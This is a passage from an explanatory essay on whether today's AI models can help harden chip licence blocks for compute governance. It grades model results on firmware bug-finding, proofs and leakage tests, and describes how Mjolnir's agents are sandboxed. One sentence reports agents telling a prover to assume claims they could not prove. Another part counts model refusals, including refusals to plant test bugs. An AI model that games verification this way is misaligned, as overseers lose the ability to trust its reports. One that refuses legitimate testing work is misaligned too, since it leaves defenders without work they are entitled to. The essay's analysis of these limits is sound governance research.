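Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that an AI weak enough to be safe without special precautions couldn't stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, unless people could already do so without it. This might seem to rule out any important use of today's AI.

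Hardening a chip is a much smaller task. A secure licence block has no effect until it is in the chips that matter, and people could write and verify most of its firmware without AI. The usefulness of today's tools here therefore doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's argument, which gives no reason to think they will fail. His argument would become relevant if someone claimed that hardened chips alone could prevent dangerous AI everywhere. That claim would also have to account for chips already sold and any that other countries make without the mechanism.

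Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has cautioned that a hardware mechanism can work as designed and still achieve little, because older chips lack it and owners will look for ways around it. AI tools can reduce bugs in the mechanism, but they can't make up for a poor choice of what to control.

### What available models have done

The table grades the tasks described in earlier sections. "Demonstrated" means an available model did the task on real code or data and a person or program checked the result. "Partly demonstrated" means the model did an easier version of the task or had only limited success. The grades don't measure whether the result would be good enough for a finished chip.

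| Task | Grade | Evidence and main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Find bugs in root-of-trust firmware | Demonstrated | Maintainers confirmed dozens of bugs, but the best scan missed half of a known set |
| Repair a reported circuit bug | Demonstrated | The best agent fixed about 70% of 417 real bugs, but passing a simulation test doesn't make a repair secure |
| Prove lemmas that people have stated | Demonstrated | Aria proved every target lemma in Iris, but it had no boot firmware to verify |
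| Run standard leakage tests on recorded traces | Demonstrated | The best model succeeded in 94.6% of assessments, but a standard test can miss leaks |
| Find bugs in RTL | Partly demonstrated | Maintainers confirmed five bugs from one scan of one design, and nobody knows how many it missed |
| Write assertions that catch bugs | Partly demonstrated | Models caught under 12% of planted bugs from a specification alone, and more when people supplied security knowledge |
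| Write formal specifications | Partly demonstrated | The best model succeeded on 77.8% of contest problems, which are much simpler than a governance rule |
| Prove a complete secure boot | Not demonstrated | The proof would have to connect the ROM, later firmware and circuits |
| Harden a whole root of trust against side channels and faults | Not demonstrated | AI can suggest defences, but engineers have to test them on the finished chip |
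| Inspect a modern AI chip | Not demonstrated | The best method described earlier used no trained model, and its test chips were older and simpler |
| Design an enclosure that resists a state | Not demonstrated | Success depends on materials, sensors and physical attacks |

Most tasks that AI does well are quick and cheap to check. Rocq accepts or rejects a proof, and a simulation shows whether a repair passes its test, so a model can fail many times and try again. An enclosure has no such check, because testing one attack may destroy the device. A more intelligent system might choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

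Engineers can quickly test a specification against examples, but somebody has to think of the example that exposes a missing rule. A better model could help a lot with finding such examples, but two governments would still have to decide what they want the rule to be.

### How much the tools did alone

MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir's agents on publicly available models, which they did not retrain. They wrote about 6,200 lines of Python to control what each agent can do and pass its results to the next one. The instructions for the agents take up only 245 lines.

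Each agent has a narrow job and a limit of between 50 and 200 model calls per run. None can use the web. Only the agent that writes proofs of concept can run build and test commands, and the system stops any command that runs longer than 15 minutes. That agent works in a separate copy of the code, and the system rejects commands that refer to files outside the permitted folders.

People choose which files Mjolnir scans, write the threat model and decide what to do about the findings. To add a project, they write four kinds of configuration file. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that agents could later propose changes to the threat model and to their own instructions, but have not built this.

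Aria worked on Iris for 380 hours without help, but it was less autonomous than that suggests. The run consisted of thousands of small tasks, and Aria never had to decide what was worth proving.

Philipp's agents had more freedom, since they wrote the programs as well as the proofs, but they told the prover to assume claims they could not prove. More autonomy would save people's time only if the checks and the specification are strong enough to catch such shortcuts.

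A workable arrangement for the licence block would look much like these projects, and no AI would have to run the whole project. An engineer would write the rule that the chip may never perform more operations than the issuer has granted. Agents would then write the firmware, search it for bugs and draft the proofs. A proof checker would test each proof, and people would review the specification and the list of assumptions.

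This arrangement may miss flaws that span several of the small tasks, such as the power-saving mode described in the previous section, which switches off the licence block. MacDonald and colleagues propose having agents audit groups of related files, which would help find some of these flaws. An AI that could consider a whole chip design at once might find more, as might a human architect with enough time.

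### When finding half the bugs isn't enough

A tool that finds half of the known bugs is very useful to a maintainer who can fix the others later. For a boot ROM, the same tool leaves a serious problem. Suppose a ROM contains five exploitable bugs and a search finds each one independently with probability r. The chance that it finds all five is r<sup>5</sup>:

| Chance of finding each bug | Chance of finding all five |
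|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The number five is invented, but for any code with more than a few bugs, a search has to be extremely thorough before the designers can expect it to have found them all.

Repeated scans can raise r only if later scans find bugs that earlier ones missed. In Mjolnir's test, both Gemini models kept missing the same bugs. For some of those bugs, supplying the relevant outside standards might help more than further scans or a better model.

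The best argument that hardening needs stronger AI is that finding every bug is difficult. Mjolnir's results give this argument some support, since it found more of the known bugs with Argon than with Flash. Attackers can also use the same tools, and better ones will appear during a chip's working life.

But designers can also reduce the risk by making the ROM smaller, paying for more human review, and proving the ROM's most important properties instead of relying on a search. These methods have limits too, and no published test shows that only a stronger model can overcome them. The evidence so far supports the claim that stronger models would make the work faster and more thorough, but not that the work has to wait for them.

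### Critical cyber ratings and restricted access

"Weak" is a misleading word for the most capable models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber ability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework reserved that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Such a model is not weak at security work, and it is not weak in Yudkowsky's sense either, because OpenAI does not consider it safe to release without special precautions.

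People could still use such a model as a limited tool, with a fixed task and an outside checker. None of the results in the table of tasks came from Astra, so they may understate what the best model can do. But a cyber rating mainly concerns attacks on computer systems, and a model that excels at those could still overlook a missing sentence in a treaty's definition of computation.

Defenders also can't assume they will get the strongest tools. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is an obstacle because engineers testing a defence often need to ask for an attack, such as a program that gets past a signature check or a plan for disturbing the processor at the right instant. A large American chip maker could probably arrange access, but a university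 laboratory or a rival government's reviewers might not be able to.

Refusals caused little trouble in Mjolnir's published runs. MacDonald and colleagues counted 11 refusals in 34 runs, and a single run with Flash makes about 6,400 model calls. The provider's safety filter blocked three of the requests, and the model itself declined the other eight. Most of the refusals came from agents that write proofs of concept or review findings, or, when the project expert was missing, from agents that audit source files.

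In preliminary experiments by MacDonald and colleagues, the models were much less willing to create new vulnerabilities and often refused. Planted bugs are the simplest way to measure how many bugs a scanner misses, because the testers know how many there are. Without them, developers have to wait for other people to find real bugs. Das and colleagues did get a language model to insert simple bugs into a processor. Conventional programs such as MutDafny can also plant bugs, although such small, mechanical changes may be less realistic. MacDonald and colleagues suggest trying less restricted models on local computers.

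Proof writing should run into fewer restrictions, because a request to prove that a counter never rises without a licence doesn't look like an attack. Reviewers who can't use the best model can still check the proofs it wrote. To write their own, they can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it may be less capable, as Kimi K2.6 was in Kan and colleagues' tests.
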